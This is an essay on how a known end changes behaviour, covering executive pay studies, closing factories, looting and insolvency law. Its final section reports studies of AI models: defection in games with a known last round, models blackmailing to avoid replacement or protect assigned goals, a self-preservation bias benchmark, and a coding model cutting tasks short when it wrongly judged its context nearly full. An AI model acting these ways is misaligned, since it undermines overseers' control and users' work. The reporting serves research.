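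In *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment* (2020), Ladika and Sautner studied 723 firms that ended these waiting periods because of FAS 123-R, an accounting rule adopted in 2004. The rule made firms deduct the cost of options from their reported profit, including options granted years earlier that had not yet vested. A firm could avoid the charge on old options by letting them vest before the rule applied to it. When firms did so, chief executives' incentives from unvested shares and options fell by 78%.

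Firms chose whether to end the waiting periods, and those with fewer large shareholders were more likely to do so. Differences between them and other firms could therefore come from poor supervision rather than the options. Ladika and Sautner instead used differences in when the rule took effect, which was the start of each firm's first financial year beginning after June 15, 2005. A firm whose year ended in December had to act before January 2006, while one whose year ended in May had started a new year on June 1, two weeks before the cutoff, and could wait until the following spring. The two groups were otherwise much alike, and most firms had chosen their financial year long before anyone proposed the rule.

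Ladika and Sautner found that investment fell in 2005 at firms with the earlier deadline and in 2006 at the others, as it should if earlier vesting makes executives cut investment. The median firm that ended its waiting periods cut total investment by $14 million, reducing both research and capital spending. Chief executives whose incentive horizons shortened more made larger cuts. Their firms soon reported higher earnings and beat analysts' forecasts more often. Over the next year, the executives exercised 65% more options and sold most of the resulting shares.

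Lasting differences between the two groups of firms are unlikely to account for this. In an earlier draft, Ladika and Sautner (2014) found no link between a firm's deadline and its investment in the years before the rule. They also noted that their method measures the effect only in firms that were willing to end the waiting periods, and that firms that would never have done so might have responded differently.

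Old pay contracts provide a similar test without a change in the rules. In *Equity Vesting and Investment*, Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2016) studied shares and options due to vest in a given quarter, mostly because of grants made years before. Their data contained 26,724 quarterly records of chief executives from 2006 to 2010. Nothing vested in 62% of these records, so they could compare the same firm in quarters with much, little or no vesting.

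When the amount vesting was one standard deviation higher, the executive sold about $140,000 more in shares that quarter, 16% above the average. Investment growth also slowed, by about $1.8 million a year for a firm with median assets, or about 11% of the average investment rate. The firm was also more likely to announce good earnings news, and executives tended to sell just afterwards.

Boards might have timed the vesting to coincide with a shortage of good projects, but they would have had to predict that shortage to the quarter, several years ahead. Edmans and colleagues repeated the test using only grants at least two years old, which boards would have found harder to time around current projects, and the result held.

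In both studies, executives are rewarded over a shorter period, but their leaving date isn't fixed. An executive whose shares vest in March may stay in her job for another decade. In the quarterly study, the average chief executive also had about $5.7 million in shares and options that would vest after the current year, which gave her a reason not to damage the company. A real last period would remove more of that restraint, so it could have a larger effect. The studies show that executives respond to when they are paid, which is behind much of the worry about departing executives, but neither study measures how executives behave once they know they are leaving.

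Jochem, Ladika and Sautner (2015), in *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity*, found that the end of the waiting periods let chief executives keep about $1.5 million more if they left, and that the rate of voluntary departures then rose from 6% to 19%. Some of the executives who cut investment may therefore have been planning to leave. Their cuts would be closer to a true last-period effect, but the investment totals combine those cuts with the ones made by executives who stayed.

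### Factories that produced more before closing

Researchers in Sweden have reported that a factory's output per worker rises once its workers know it will close, which they call the *closedown effect*. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people worked less hard when they had no future with an organization. Bergman and Wigblad (1999) studied four declining workplaces under an open or hidden threat of closure and found surprising rises in productivity. They concluded that managers had lost interest in keeping up the established order and workers used the freedom to reorganize production themselves, rather than that managers had frightened people into working harder.

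Magnus Hansson's thesis, *On closedowns*, also describes productivity that fluctuates but rises overall under the threat of closure. According to a press release from idw, a German science news service, he used factories' own production statistics and studied three companies in depth. In several cases, people without formal authority took on more responsibility and became informal leaders. By contrast, Hansson says, job cuts at a factory that stays open hamper production. He suggests that workers at a closing factory eventually know what will happen to them, while those at a shrinking one remain uncertain and come into conflict.

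Some managers keep control during a closure. In the 29-month closure that Häsänen, Hellgren and Hansson (2011) studied, management kept setting high targets for productivity and efficiency. The researchers argue that employees gradually accepted the closure and adopted new career goals for afterwards, so finishing the work became a step towards those goals.

This explanation fits the theory of repeated dealings better than it may seem. A fixed closing date ends workers' dealings with the factory, but they keep their reputation with other employers. Most will need new jobs, and some may want a good reference.

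It is less clear how much harder anyone worked. Suppose the bracket maker employs eight people who together make 8,000 brackets a month and two who develop new products, so output is 800 brackets per employee. When she decides to close, she stops development and lets those two go. Output per employee rises 25%, to 1,000, although the remaining eight work as before. A factory could also produce more for a while by cancelling training days or skipping maintenance stops.

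If a factory is chosen for closure after an unusually bad year, its performance may also recover on its own, as trainees' earnings can in Ashenfelter's dip. Comparing it with similar factories that stayed open would help to rule this out. The Swedish evidence comes mainly from a handful of closures, which researchers may have chosen to study because the results were striking. It gives good reason to doubt that a known end always lowers performance, but not a reliable estimate of how often performance rises.

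Some of this research divides a closure into an *advance notice period*, after the announcement, and a *countdown period* closer to the end. In four closures of varying length, researchers found that the rise in productivity could be expected during the countdown. Averaging productivity over the whole time since the announcement might hide that rise.

### The date on which the end became known

The date an agent learned of her exit is often more useful for studying it than the date she left. A decline that causes the exit can begin at any time, but a horizon effect can begin only once she has some reason to expect an end.

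Suppose the furniture maker compares the bracket maker's ratings with those of suppliers that stay open. The bracket maker learns at the end of the fourth quarter that she will close. The figures below show how many points her ratings are above or below those of the other suppliers.

| Quarter | Earlier trend only | Response to the news only | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
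| 2 | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| 3 | −6 | 0 | −6 |
| 4 | −8 | 0 | −8 |
| 5 | −10 | −5 | −15 |
| 6 | −12 | −10 | −22 |

If both causes are at work, the furniture maker can extend the earlier trend, which would have reached −12 by the sixth quarter, and attribute the remaining 10 points to the news. This works only if the trend would have continued at the same pace. If the foreman's illness caused faster losses as customers gave up, the ratings would have dropped more steeply in the fifth quarter even without the news.

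Malani and Reif (2015), in *Interpreting Pre-trends as Anticipation*, point out that a change before an event may mean that people saw the event coming. Researchers often treat such a change as a sign that the outcome influenced the event. Malani and Reif studied how American state laws that limited lawsuits affected the number of doctors. Their estimate of the effect roughly doubled when they treated earlier changes as anticipation rather than ignoring anticipation. A researcher who subtracts such changes as an unrelated trend can therefore remove part of the effect she wants to measure.

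When rumours precede the announcement of a closure, comparing behaviour before and after the announcement can give the wrong effect. Suppose certainty of closure would lower the bracket maker's rating by 10 points, and a partial expectation would lower it in proportion. Over three quarters she comes to think closure 20%, 50% and then 80% likely, and in the fourth she decides to close and announces it. Her rating is 2, 5, 8 and then 10 points below its usual level. If the furniture maker treats the quarter before the announcement as normal, he finds an effect of only 2 points. If he extends the earlier trend of 3 points a quarter, he expects her rating to be 11 points below usual and concludes that the announcement improved her work by a point. Both conclusions are wrong, because the whole 10-point fall was a response to the expected closure.

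Leaks of this kind probably affected the firms that ended waiting periods on options. Ladika and Sautner note in their 2014 draft that managers could have expected the change by late 2004 or early 2005, although some boards approved it only late in the financial year. Managers therefore had time to cut investment before the board's vote, and a researcher who counted only later cuts would have missed some of the response.

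With a legal term limit, there may be no date of discovery, because a legislator who enters a chamber with a three-term limit knows about it on her first day. She expects the end during her earlier terms too, though it is further away, so comparing those terms with her last one may understate the limit's full effect. Early notice also gives her time to prepare for another office, which could keep her working hard. The date of discovery is most informative when a court or a new law ends a career without warning, since the agent then has a period in which she expected to continue.

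### A horizon effect may still be sensible

An end date fixed from outside helps show that the coming end changed people's behaviour, but it does not show whether they broke an obligation. Edmans (2019) makes this point about executives in *The long term consequences of short term incentives*. Even if their incentives cause an action, it is difficult to show that the action erodes the company's long-term value.

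Suppose an executive cancels $14 million of projects just before her shares vest. If the projects would have returned $20 million in today's money, the cut loses shareholders $6 million. If they would have returned $8 million, it saves them $6 million. The accounts would show the same cut in either case.

Edmans and colleagues looked for indirect signs of which was more common. Operating costs as a share of sales did not change when more shares vested, and neither did sales growth, though an executive who was making her company more efficient might be expected to improve these too. The link between vesting and investment was generally weaker in firms with more large shareholders, who have reason to look beyond current earnings. These findings count somewhat against a general drive for efficiency. They do not establish that the cancelled projects were good ones, because Edmans and colleagues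 could observe how much a firm invested but not how well.

Similarly, Fouirnaies and Hall could count legislators' bills and missed votes, but they do not know what the legislators did instead. A bill can take a long time to pass, so a legislator may reasonably decide not to start one that nobody will defend after she has gone. That reason does less to excuse missed votes, but she may have spent the time helping constituents with problems that never reach the floor.

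## Who bears the cost of the change?

When a known end changes an agent's behaviour, an observer can start to tell cheating from orderly wind-down by asking who loses from the change. The answer depends on whether only the agent is leaving or the whole organization is closing.

### The agent's horizon and the asset's

When a chief executive retires, the company carries on. Liu and Liu point out that a manager's tenure is much shorter than a firm's lifespan, so many of her decisions succeed or fail under a successor. The manager of a closing plant may have just as little time left, but the plant closes when she leaves.

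The apprentice in the earlier example costs $100,000 to train and then saves $30,000 a year. Two managers, each with two years left, refuse to train one. Two years of savings are worth about $56,000 today, so if the first manager's plant closes when she leaves, her refusal saves the owners $44,000. The second manager's plant will run for another twenty years, which makes the savings worth $374,000 today, and her refusal costs the owners $274,000.

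An observer has to compare the agent's horizon with how long the asset will go on doing anybody good or harm. If both end on the same day, a cut destroys little that anyone would have enjoyed later, but if the asset outlasts the agent, the cut may harm someone else.

Some things that a closing plant uses, makes or discards will outlast it. A leased press goes back to its owner, a bracket has to hold up a shelf for ten years, and solvent poured behind the workshop stays in the ground. The closure can justify ending research on a new bracket, but it doesn't justify dumping the solvent.

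### Four acts in one closing year

Suppose the bracket maker runs her business as a limited company, so she does not have to pay its debts herself. In January she decides to close in December. In February she ends research on a new product, and in March she stops the monthly test of the emergency brakes on her presses. In November she takes $60,000 in deposits for brackets promised for the following February. She also sells steel worth $50,000 to her brother for $20,000, and he agrees to share the profit with her. In December the company owes customers and suppliers $200,000 and has $100,000 left.

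The coming closure prompted all four acts, so each is a horizon effect. Five tests can help to sort them.

| Test | What wind-down predicts | What opportunism predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Do the cuts follow payback time? | Slow-paying activities stop first and quick-paying ones continue | The agent also cuts things that pay quickly, if others get the benefit |
| Who bears the cost? | The agent, her principal or people who agreed to it | People who did not agree to it |
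| Does the agent hide the change? | She could tell the people it affects | It works only while they don't know |
| Does it shrink under closer monitoring or deferred pay? | It continues, because an informed monitor would approve | It shrinks or stops |
| What do successors or creditors find? | Unfinished projects and accurate accounts | Missing assets, hidden debts or neglected equipment |

### Payback time and the people who pay

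Ending the research fits the payback rule, since the new product would earn nothing for years, but stopping the brake test does not. If the test costs $200 a month and prevents injuries that would cost $1,000 a month on average, it pays for itself at once, so the short time left cannot justify stopping it.

The test stops being worthwhile to the bracket maker because other people bear most of the cost of an injury. Suppose only $100 of the $1,000 would fall on her immediately. In a normal year, the test is worth another $300 a month to her because accidents would also raise her later insurance premiums and drive away staff. Closing removes those later costs. Skipping the test then saves her $200 and loses her a benefit of only $100, while her workers bear the other risks.

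Payback time can mislead an observer who counts a retiring executive's remaining years instead of the company's, because last-period cheating and orderly wind-down would then both predict that she will cut slow research. A firm that has run out of cash may also skip $200 of maintenance that would soon pay for itself, even if its owner would gladly pay for it.

The payback rule does not help with the deposits or the steel, because neither is an investment, so the observer has to look at who loses money. The customers lose their deposits. Selling the steel cheaply costs the company's creditors a total of $30,000, because the company can now repay only 50 cents of every dollar it owes instead of 65. Ending the research deprives nobody of anything the company had promised.

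Outsiders also lose when an honest business fails. If the foreman's illness had ruined the company, its creditors might have received the same 50 cents, so an unpaid debt does not by itself show opportunism. It can be hard to tell what people agreed to. A customer who buys brackets at a clearance price, with written notice that there is no warranty, has accepted a risk that a customer who paid full price in March has not.

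### Secrecy

Stopping research would save the bracket maker money even if she told everyone about it. But nobody who knew about the December closure would have paid her a deposit in November for delivery in February. She also has to hide the brake tests from the safety inspector and the price of the steel from her creditors.

Owners sometimes have honest reasons to keep a closure secret. If the bracket maker announces the closure in January, her best workers may leave in February, and she may be unable to finish orders she has already accepted. She can keep quiet about the date for that reason and still refuse any order she cannot fill.

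Opportunism can also take place in the open. *Looting* (Akerlof and Romer, 1993) describes a 1988 trade between the Southmark Corporation and San Jacinto Savings and Loan, a Texas lender that Southmark owned. Southmark gave San Jacinto a group of companies in exchange for real estate. Regulators had to approve the trade because the two firms were affiliated, and they did so after an investment bank valued the companies at $140.6 million. By 1990 it was clear that the companies were worth less than nothing. The regulators had approved the trade without knowing its true terms.

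Published research budgets pose the same problem, so an observer should ask both whether the agent disclosed the act and whether the people affected knew enough to object.

### Monitoring and deferred pay

Directors who understand that an executive may be tempted to cut research at her shareholders' expense can change her pay to remove the temptation. Cheng (2004), in *R&D expenditures and CEO compensation*, tested whether pay committees, the directors who set executives' pay, do this. He looked at two situations in which the temptation should be strong, when the chief executive is approaching retirement and when the company faces a small loss or drop in earnings that a modest research cut might erase.

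In both situations, changes in the value of the executive's yearly stock options rose and fell with changes in research spending, but there was no significant link at other times. Total yearly pay showed a similar pattern. Cheng also found that research spending did not fall in either situation and concluded that the committees had effectively reduced the opportunistic cuts.

The executive in an earlier example would gain $200,000 in bonus pay by cancelling a $10 million research project. If the committee reduces her options by $30,000 for every $1 million she cuts from research, cancelling would lose her $300,000 in options, so she would do better to keep the project.

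The timing of the pay link that Cheng found suggests that the committees feared opportunistic cuts to research, because a committee that just liked research could have rewarded it every year. But we can't tell from the timing how many executives would have cheated.

The committees may also have feared that retiring executives would hide bad news about research to raise the share price. Ramanan and Gong, in *R&D investment, Disclosure and the Horizon Problem*, predict that companies will tie a retiring executive's pay more closely to research and less closely to the share price. In their model, this gives her less reason to hide bad news. Cheng's result is as consistent with this aim as with preventing research cuts.

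Pay committees also seem to watch the accounts more closely before an executive leaves. Liu and Liu cite a study by Huson, Tian, Wiedman and Wier (2012), which found that in the years before voluntary departures, committees setting cash pay gave less weight to profit increases from accounting entries that managers can adjust than to other parts of profit. In their own study, Liu and Liu found that retiring executives were less likely to manipulate such entries at companies with larger boards and pay committees.

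However, monitoring can also stop sensible cuts. The new pay rule would make the executive keep the $10 million project even if it were worth only $8 million to the company, so a cut is not necessarily opportunistic just because monitoring prevents it. The observer also needs to know whether the monitor could tell a good project from a bad one.

Monitoring gives a clearer answer in the bracket maker's case. If a safety inspector visited every month, the bracket maker would resume the brake test. If a bank held the deposits until delivery, she would have no reason to collect them, and an open auction of the steel would prevent the cheap sale. None of these measures would give her a reason to restart the research.

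### What people find afterwards

If a new chief executive quickly restarts projects that her predecessor cancelled and they succeed, the cuts probably harmed the company. If she leaves them cancelled, they may have been poor projects, or she may prefer her own ideas. She may also exaggerate the problems she inherited, as in a "big bath".

Liu and Liu report that Kalyta (2009) found no unusual share returns around chief executives' retirements in general, but found negative unusual returns when the executive's pension depended on the company's performance. Investors may have learned, or only suspected, that these executives had raised profits to increase their pensions.

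A closed business has no new manager to look into its past, so creditors or an officer acting for them have to do it. At the bracket company, they would find half-finished drawings, a brake log with no entries after March, and February orders with no steel to fill them. If the brother bought the steel and resold it a week later for $50,000, that would be strong evidence that he had paid too little. A resale two years later would be much weaker evidence, because the price of steel might have changed.

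### When the owners plan to go bankrupt

Akerlof and Romer describe a form of opportunism in which the owners cause the failure themselves. They call it looting and define it as going bankrupt for profit at society's expense. One of their main cases is the American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, of the 1980s, lenders whose deposits the government guaranteed.

In their simplest model, V is the true value of a firm after its debts, and M is the most that its owner can pay herself before it fails. She does best by running the firm well if M is less than V, and by taking M and leaving the debts to the government if M is greater. Once she decides to take M, a dollar she takes out now is worth a dollar to her, but a dollar the firm will earn later is worth nothing to her because it will go to the creditors.

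The total loss can be much larger than the owner's gain. Suppose a thrift is worth $10 million. The owner could pay herself $15 million if its accounts showed higher profits, so she backs a building project that lets the thrift book large profits early but eventually loses $30 million. The thrift's value falls to minus $20 million, and to minus $35 million after she takes her $15 million. She is $5 million better off than if she had run it honestly, while the government must cover $35 million.

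Akerlof and Romer dispute other economists' explanation of reckless lending at thrifts as gambling. An owner whose thrift is nearly worthless may take large risks, because she keeps any winnings and the government bears any losses. But they argue that a gambler still wants to win, so she would check that her borrowers were real and keep proper records of their loans. Many thrifts did not verify loan applications, and some did not even ask borrowers to fill them in. This argument resembles the brake test, since checking an application costs little and saves money as soon as it keeps out a bad borrower.

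Missing paperwork at a single lender could be a sign of incompetence or of looting. It is better evidence of looting when money has also moved to the owner on generous terms, for example through trades between affiliated companies.

Looting also shifts the concern from the manager's horizon to the owner's. Research on chief executives focuses on the risk that the manager will leave before the owners feel the damage. In Akerlof and Romer's account, some managers of thrifts with many scattered owners wanted to keep their jobs and reputations, and this protected the creditors. The worst abuses took place where a single owner controlled the managers. The owners' consent therefore doesn't prove that an act was part of an orderly wind-down.

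Private lenders would demand collateral or charge more rather than keep lending on terms that let owners loot them. Akerlof and Romer assume that the government accepts bad terms and can afford to do so for a long time. Looting is therefore most likely where the people who will bear the loss cannot refuse the deal or do not understand it.

### How insolvency law judges intent

Courts have had to tell dishonest transfers from honest ones for more than four centuries. In the United States, the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Voidable Transactions Act* (2014) is a model state law, descended from an English statute of 1571, that lets creditors undo certain transfers. Because direct proof of intent is rare, courts look for *badges of fraud*, circumstances that often accompany an attempt to keep property from creditors.

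The model law lists eleven such circumstances, including a transfer to an insider such as a relative, concealment, a price well below the property's value, a debtor who cannot pay her debts, and a creditor who had already sued or threatened to sue. A single circumstance may be relevant, but it does not create a presumption against the debtor. The court must also consider evidence in her favour.

The Uniform Law Commission cites cases that show how courts combine the badges. In a 1964 Texas case, a debtor transferred all property within creditors' reach to a relative for too little money while a lawsuit was pending, and the court undid the transfer. In a 1946 Missouri case, a father sold property to his son for somewhat less than it was worth. The court let the sale stand because the price was not grossly low and there were no other badges. In a 1955 New Mexico case, a daughter transferred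 everything she had to her mother, but the transfer stood because the mother paid the full price and took possession.

Some combinations of facts are enough to undo a transfer, whatever the debtor intended. For example, existing creditors can undo a transfer if the debtor received too little for the property and was insolvent at the time. The bracket maker's sale to her brother meets that test if her company already owed more than it owned in November. Her creditors would not have to prove that she meant to harm them, and she could not save the sale by showing that she only wanted to help her brother.

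The federal bankruptcy code, in govinfo's *Title 11—Bankruptcy*, has a similar rule for transfers made in the two years before a bankruptcy filing. The trustee, who gathers the bankrupt company's property for its creditors, can undo a transfer by proving intent, or by proving that the company received too little and was in one of several conditions, such as insolvency. Because this *look-back period* is fixed, the trustee does not have to find out exactly when the owner first expected to fail, which researchers who study exits often cannot do either.

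Another rule applies even when nobody has underpaid. Suppose the bracket maker repaid a genuine $40,000 loan from her brother in full in June, and the company filed for bankruptcy in December, leaving everyone else with 50 cents on the dollar. According to *Avoidance Powers*, an archived U.S. Department of Justice manual, a trustee can recover a payment that favours one creditor if the company was insolvent when it paid and did so in the 90 days before the filing, or in the year before it if the creditor was an insider. The brother counts as an insider, so he would have to return the money even if he had not known that the company was insolvent.

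According to the manual, this rule serves equality among creditors and is "not directed at wrongdoing." Ordinary payments on ordinary terms are exempt, partly so that suppliers will keep dealing with a troubled firm. The rule therefore helps share out a loss, but a trustee's recovery of a payment does not by itself show that anyone cheated.

British law deals more directly with a director's conduct as her company nears its end. Under section 214 of the *Insolvency Act 1986*, she can be liable for *wrongful trading* if the company goes into insolvent liquidation, meaning it closes without enough assets to pay its debts and the costs of closing. The court determines when she knew, or should have concluded, that there was no reasonable prospect of avoiding insolvent liquidation. Her only defence is that from then on she took every step she ought to have taken to reduce creditors' losses. If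 she did not, the court may order her to contribute to the company's assets.

The court judges a director against a reasonably diligent person with the knowledge and skill her job requires, plus any extra knowledge and skill she has. She cannot excuse herself by saying she never looked at the accounts, and a director who is an experienced accountant has to meet a higher standard than a novice.

Section 214 does not require a director to stop trading at once. If the bracket maker already has the steel for an order, finishing it may bring in more money for creditors than scrapping it would. Taking deposits for brackets that she will never make only creates more creditors. Ending research is easy to defend, since it leaves more money to pay debts. But a court judges these decisions after the company has failed, when the failure may seem more predictable than it did at the time.

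### When the owners agree and the customers lose

Insolvency law mainly protects people a company owes money. It helps less when the company can pay all its debts but a cut still harms its customers.

Suppose the bracket company's two owners agree to stop making spare parts a year before they close. This saves them $10,000 and costs their customers $40,000 in shelves that nobody can repair. If the company had promised spare parts for five years, the cut is opportunism, even though both owners approved it and gained from it. If the company had made spare parts only as a favour, the cut is wind-down, because the customers lose a benefit they had no right to expect.

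The difficult case lies between these two. The contract may not mention spare parts, but the company's salesman always did, and customers paid extra because of them. Those customers have already paid for something the owners now refuse to supply. An observer could test this by comparing the company's prices with those of a rival that offered no spare parts. If the prices were the same, the claim that customers had bought a promise of spare parts would be much weaker.

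If the owners announce the cut six months ahead and offer a last chance to order, customers can stock up, and the $40,000 loss may shrink to $5,000. If the owners refuse to give notice because informed customers would demand a lower price for the remaining brackets, they are profiting from the customers' ignorance.

An owner who breaks an obligation without gaining from it has not been opportunistic in the sense used here. Suppose the bracket maker has $100,000 left and owes $200,000. If she pays one small supplier in full because he would otherwise go out of business, her other creditors receive less than their share. A trustee might recover the payment, but she gained nothing from making it.

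Consent can be doubtful even when people give it openly. The bracket maker might tell her workers that she has stopped testing the brakes and offer each $50 a month to keep working. A worker who signs the form may have accepted the risk if he understands the danger and could easily find another job. His consent is more doubtful if he needs the wages until December and doesn't know how often brakes fail.

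## What AI systems have done when an end was in sight

An experimenter can give two copies of an AI model the same instructions and history, tell only one of them that the end is near, and compare what they do. The copy that wasn't told shows roughly how the model would have behaved with no end in sight. Studies of people lack this comparison because nobody can put the same bracket maker through the same year twice.

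Many experiments fall short of this because every copy faces the same end or because the news of the end comes with other changes. The experiments described here use *large language models*, AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text and respond in text.

### Games with a known last round

In the simplest experiments, models play the prisoner's dilemma for a fixed number of rounds. Usually, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect (betray each other). If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other player gets nothing.

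Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play ten-round games. GPT-4 never cooperated again with a partner that had defected once, even though the partner cooperated in every later round. When the researchers told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it started cooperating again in the third round. GPT-4 behaved differently in games of the same length, so the end alone cannot explain why it defected in the last rounds. Because no game was longer or shorter, the experiment cannot show whether the end had any effect.

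In a much larger experiment, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) told 25 models how many rounds they would play. The cooperation rates given here combine results from the prisoner's dilemma and similar games, such as ones in which players pay into a shared fund. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than 54% of the time through the ninth, but never in the tenth. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated almost always in the first round and 57% of the time in the tenth, compared with a typical 10% to 20% for people in that round. OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3% of the time in every round.

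Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Nano look almost the same in the last round, but only Gemini changed its behaviour at the end. GPT-5 Nano had defected from the start, so nothing suggests that the end caused its last defection. Its defections could still be a response to the known end, because a player who reasons backwards from the tenth round, as in the chain-store argument, will defect in the first. A researcher could test this by having GPT-5 Nano play without a known last round.

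The decline in Claude Opus 4.6's cooperation from nearly 100% to 57% may have little to do with the game ending. The most advanced models in this experiment played against simple programs, some of which defect often. Over all rounds, Claude cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent had defected. If 60% of its opponents cooperated in the ninth round, those rates alone would produce a cooperation rate of about 57% in the tenth. The same calculation for Gemini 3 Pro gives about 48%, so its opponents' behaviour cannot explain why its cooperation fell to zero.

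Affonso suggests Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but allows that it may just not reason backwards in these games. The advanced models played each combination of game and opponent only once, so their exact percentages are uncertain.

Some models mention the end of the game when they explain why they defected. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), Mixtral defected in the last of three rounds against a partner that had cooperated twice. Its stated reason was that the partner would have no future rounds in which to respond. An agent in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) moved slightly towards selfish play in the ninth round and made the purely selfish choice in the final one.

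Cooperation can also fade over a game without anyone thinking about the end. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that three of twelve models showed the decline in cooperation that people usually show over a repeated dilemma. It also tested a simple program in a related game, where players decide how much of their money to put into a shared fund. The program bases its contribution on what others gave, not on how many rounds remain. Its contributions still fell from 48% of its money to 7%, much as people's do.

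A last round also cannot influence a player that does not know about it. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects an earlier version of the same paper, which compared the models' play with what theory predicts when players know the final round. The prompts never mentioned that the game would last 15 rounds, so the models' steady cooperation, at 89% to 95% through the last round, is not evidence of how they behave when they know the end is coming.

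### Games that might end at any time

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran prisoner's dilemma tournaments in which a match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round, and they told the models which chance applied.

Against an opponent that cooperates until the first betrayal and then defects for the rest of the match, a player who always cooperates gets 3 points a round. A player who always defects gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round. With a 10% chance of ending after each round, a match lasts ten rounds on average if nothing else cuts it short, so cooperating earns 30 points on average and defecting earns 14. Defecting becomes the better choice once the chance of ending exceeds 50%.

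| Chance of ending after each round | Expected points from cooperating | Expected points from defecting | Cooperation by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Cooperation by GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 12 | 8 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 | 2% | 96% |

Gemini's cooperation collapsed where the theory predicts, while GPT-4o mini became more cooperative. One of GPT-4o mini's explanations mentioned the 75% chance of ending and still recommended cooperating to build trust.

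Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, but the stated chance of ending explains the collapse in Gemini's cooperation much better than its opponents' defection does. Successful players multiplied from one phase to the next, so by the later phases of the 75% tournament Gemini was playing mostly against copies of itself, which also defected. Their defection cannot explain much of the collapse, because three-quarters of the matches lasted only one round, and in a first round Gemini had seen nothing of its opponent's behaviour.

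The models' written explanations support the same conclusion, but they are weaker evidence because a model that was going to defect anyway might mention the end as a justification. In a sample from the 25% tournament, Gemini cooperated 62.5% of the time when its explanation mentioned how long the game might last and 81.6% of the time when it did not.

A horizon effect can appear as lower cooperation throughout a game, without a drop in the last round. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compared games of fixed length with games that had a stated chance of continuing. A model with 32 billion parameters cooperated less in the fixed-length games, but it did not cut its cooperation further in the final round. Smaller models played the same way in both kinds of game. An observer who looked only for a sudden change at the end would have missed the larger model's response.

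The experiment closest to the ideal comparison is *Coopshift* (2026), which gave models identical scripted histories and asked each for a single decision. It told the models in some prompts that this was the final round, and in others that there was a 99% chance of another. Because the histories were identical, past betrayals could not explain differences between the two sets of prompts. On average, the prospect of another round made models take more care of a shared resource and had little effect on how much they paid into a common fund. In the traveller's dilemma, where two players do best together if both claim a high payment, it made them claim less, which is less cooperative. The prompts about continuing also said that others would see the model's actions and that it should maximize its long-run points, so the experiment measures the combined effect of all three statements.

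These games can show a horizon effect, but a defection in them is not necessarily opportunism. Payne and Alloui-Cros told the models to maximize their total score. Gemini had promised its opponents nothing, and it followed its instructions by defecting in a short match. The case would be different for a purchasing agent that broke a signed contract in its last week, even if it reasoned the same way.

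### Threats of replacement

In other experiments, researchers tell a model that its operator may replace it. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) describes Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* tests (2025), in which models in a fictional setting resorted to blackmail to avoid replacement or to protect an assigned goal. Anthropic separately varied whether the model faced replacement and whether its goal conflicted with the company's.

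This design can separate misconduct that happens near an end from misconduct caused by it. In a hypothetical example, a model does harm in 5 of 100 runs with neither the threat of replacement nor the conflict, in 35 with only the conflict, and in 45 with both. Someone who saw only the last group might blame the threat for all 45 cases, but 35 of them would have happened without it, so the threat adds only 10.

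Even those 10 cases would not be examples of the last-period problem, because a model that blackmails someone to stop its replacement still has a chance of continuing. The blackmail would serve no purpose if the replacement were certain. To test for the last-period problem, researchers would have to tell the model that nothing can prevent the shutdown and then see whether it treats customers or colleagues worse.

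A model may also do harm to protect its goal rather than to keep itself running. Jaipersaud and Creager gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct cases in which it had to either do something harmful to preserve an assigned goal or refuse and lose the goal. They first had the model rate the importance of the goals and the severity of the harms through pairwise comparisons. The model favoured harm more when it had rated the goal as more important, and less when it had rated the harm as more severe. Together the two ratings explained over half of the variation in cases that the researchers had held back for testing.

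Jaipersaud and Creager also split the rate of harmful acts into two parts:

share of runs with harm = share of runs that reach a decision × share of those decisions that are harmful

In simulated work settings, where Qwen had to act over several steps, low rates of harm came mostly from runs that never reached a decision, not from refusals. The rate fell further when the model had to discover more of the facts itself. A model that does harm in 10 of 100 runs, for example, may have faced the choice every time and refused in 90, or it may have reached a decision in only 20 runs and chosen harm in half of them. A low rate of misconduct before a shutdown could therefore mean that a model never noticed what it could gain.

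*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models' advice rather than their actions. It gives each model the role of a company's current system and asks whether the company should retire it. It asks this in opposite forms, such as whether to switch systems and whether to fight to keep the old one, so a model that agrees with everything will contradict itself. The answers can reveal a bias towards staying in use, but a model that argues against its own retirement might still serve customers honestly until its last day.

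### Work near the end of a model's memory

A language model can consider only a limited amount of text at once. This limit, its *context window*, is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As a long task fills the window, the model approaches a kind of end, though the task may be unfinished.

Cognition, the company behind the AI programmer Devin, reports in *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) that the model took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it judged that its context window was nearly full, even if plenty of room remained. It also wrote more notes summarizing its progress. Instructions at the start of the prompt did not stop it from finishing early, so the engineers repeated them at the end.

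They found a better remedy by turning on a version with a one-million-token window but letting the model use only 200,000 tokens. Sonnet 4.5 then worked normally. Its usable space had not grown, so its behaviour must have changed because it appeared to have more space. This is good evidence of a horizon effect, although it comes from a company's account of its own engineering and includes no figures for this comparison.

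The shortcuts might have been sensible if the context window had been almost full. Suppose a thorough repair to a program takes 12,000 tokens and a quick patch takes 3,000. A model with 5,000 tokens left should choose the patch, since half of a thorough repair may be useless. If it actually has 20,000 left, the patch is a mistake. Cognition found that Sonnet 4.5 consistently underestimated its remaining space, so a wrong estimate explains the behaviour without any motive to cheat, and the model gained nothing obvious from giving the user worse work.

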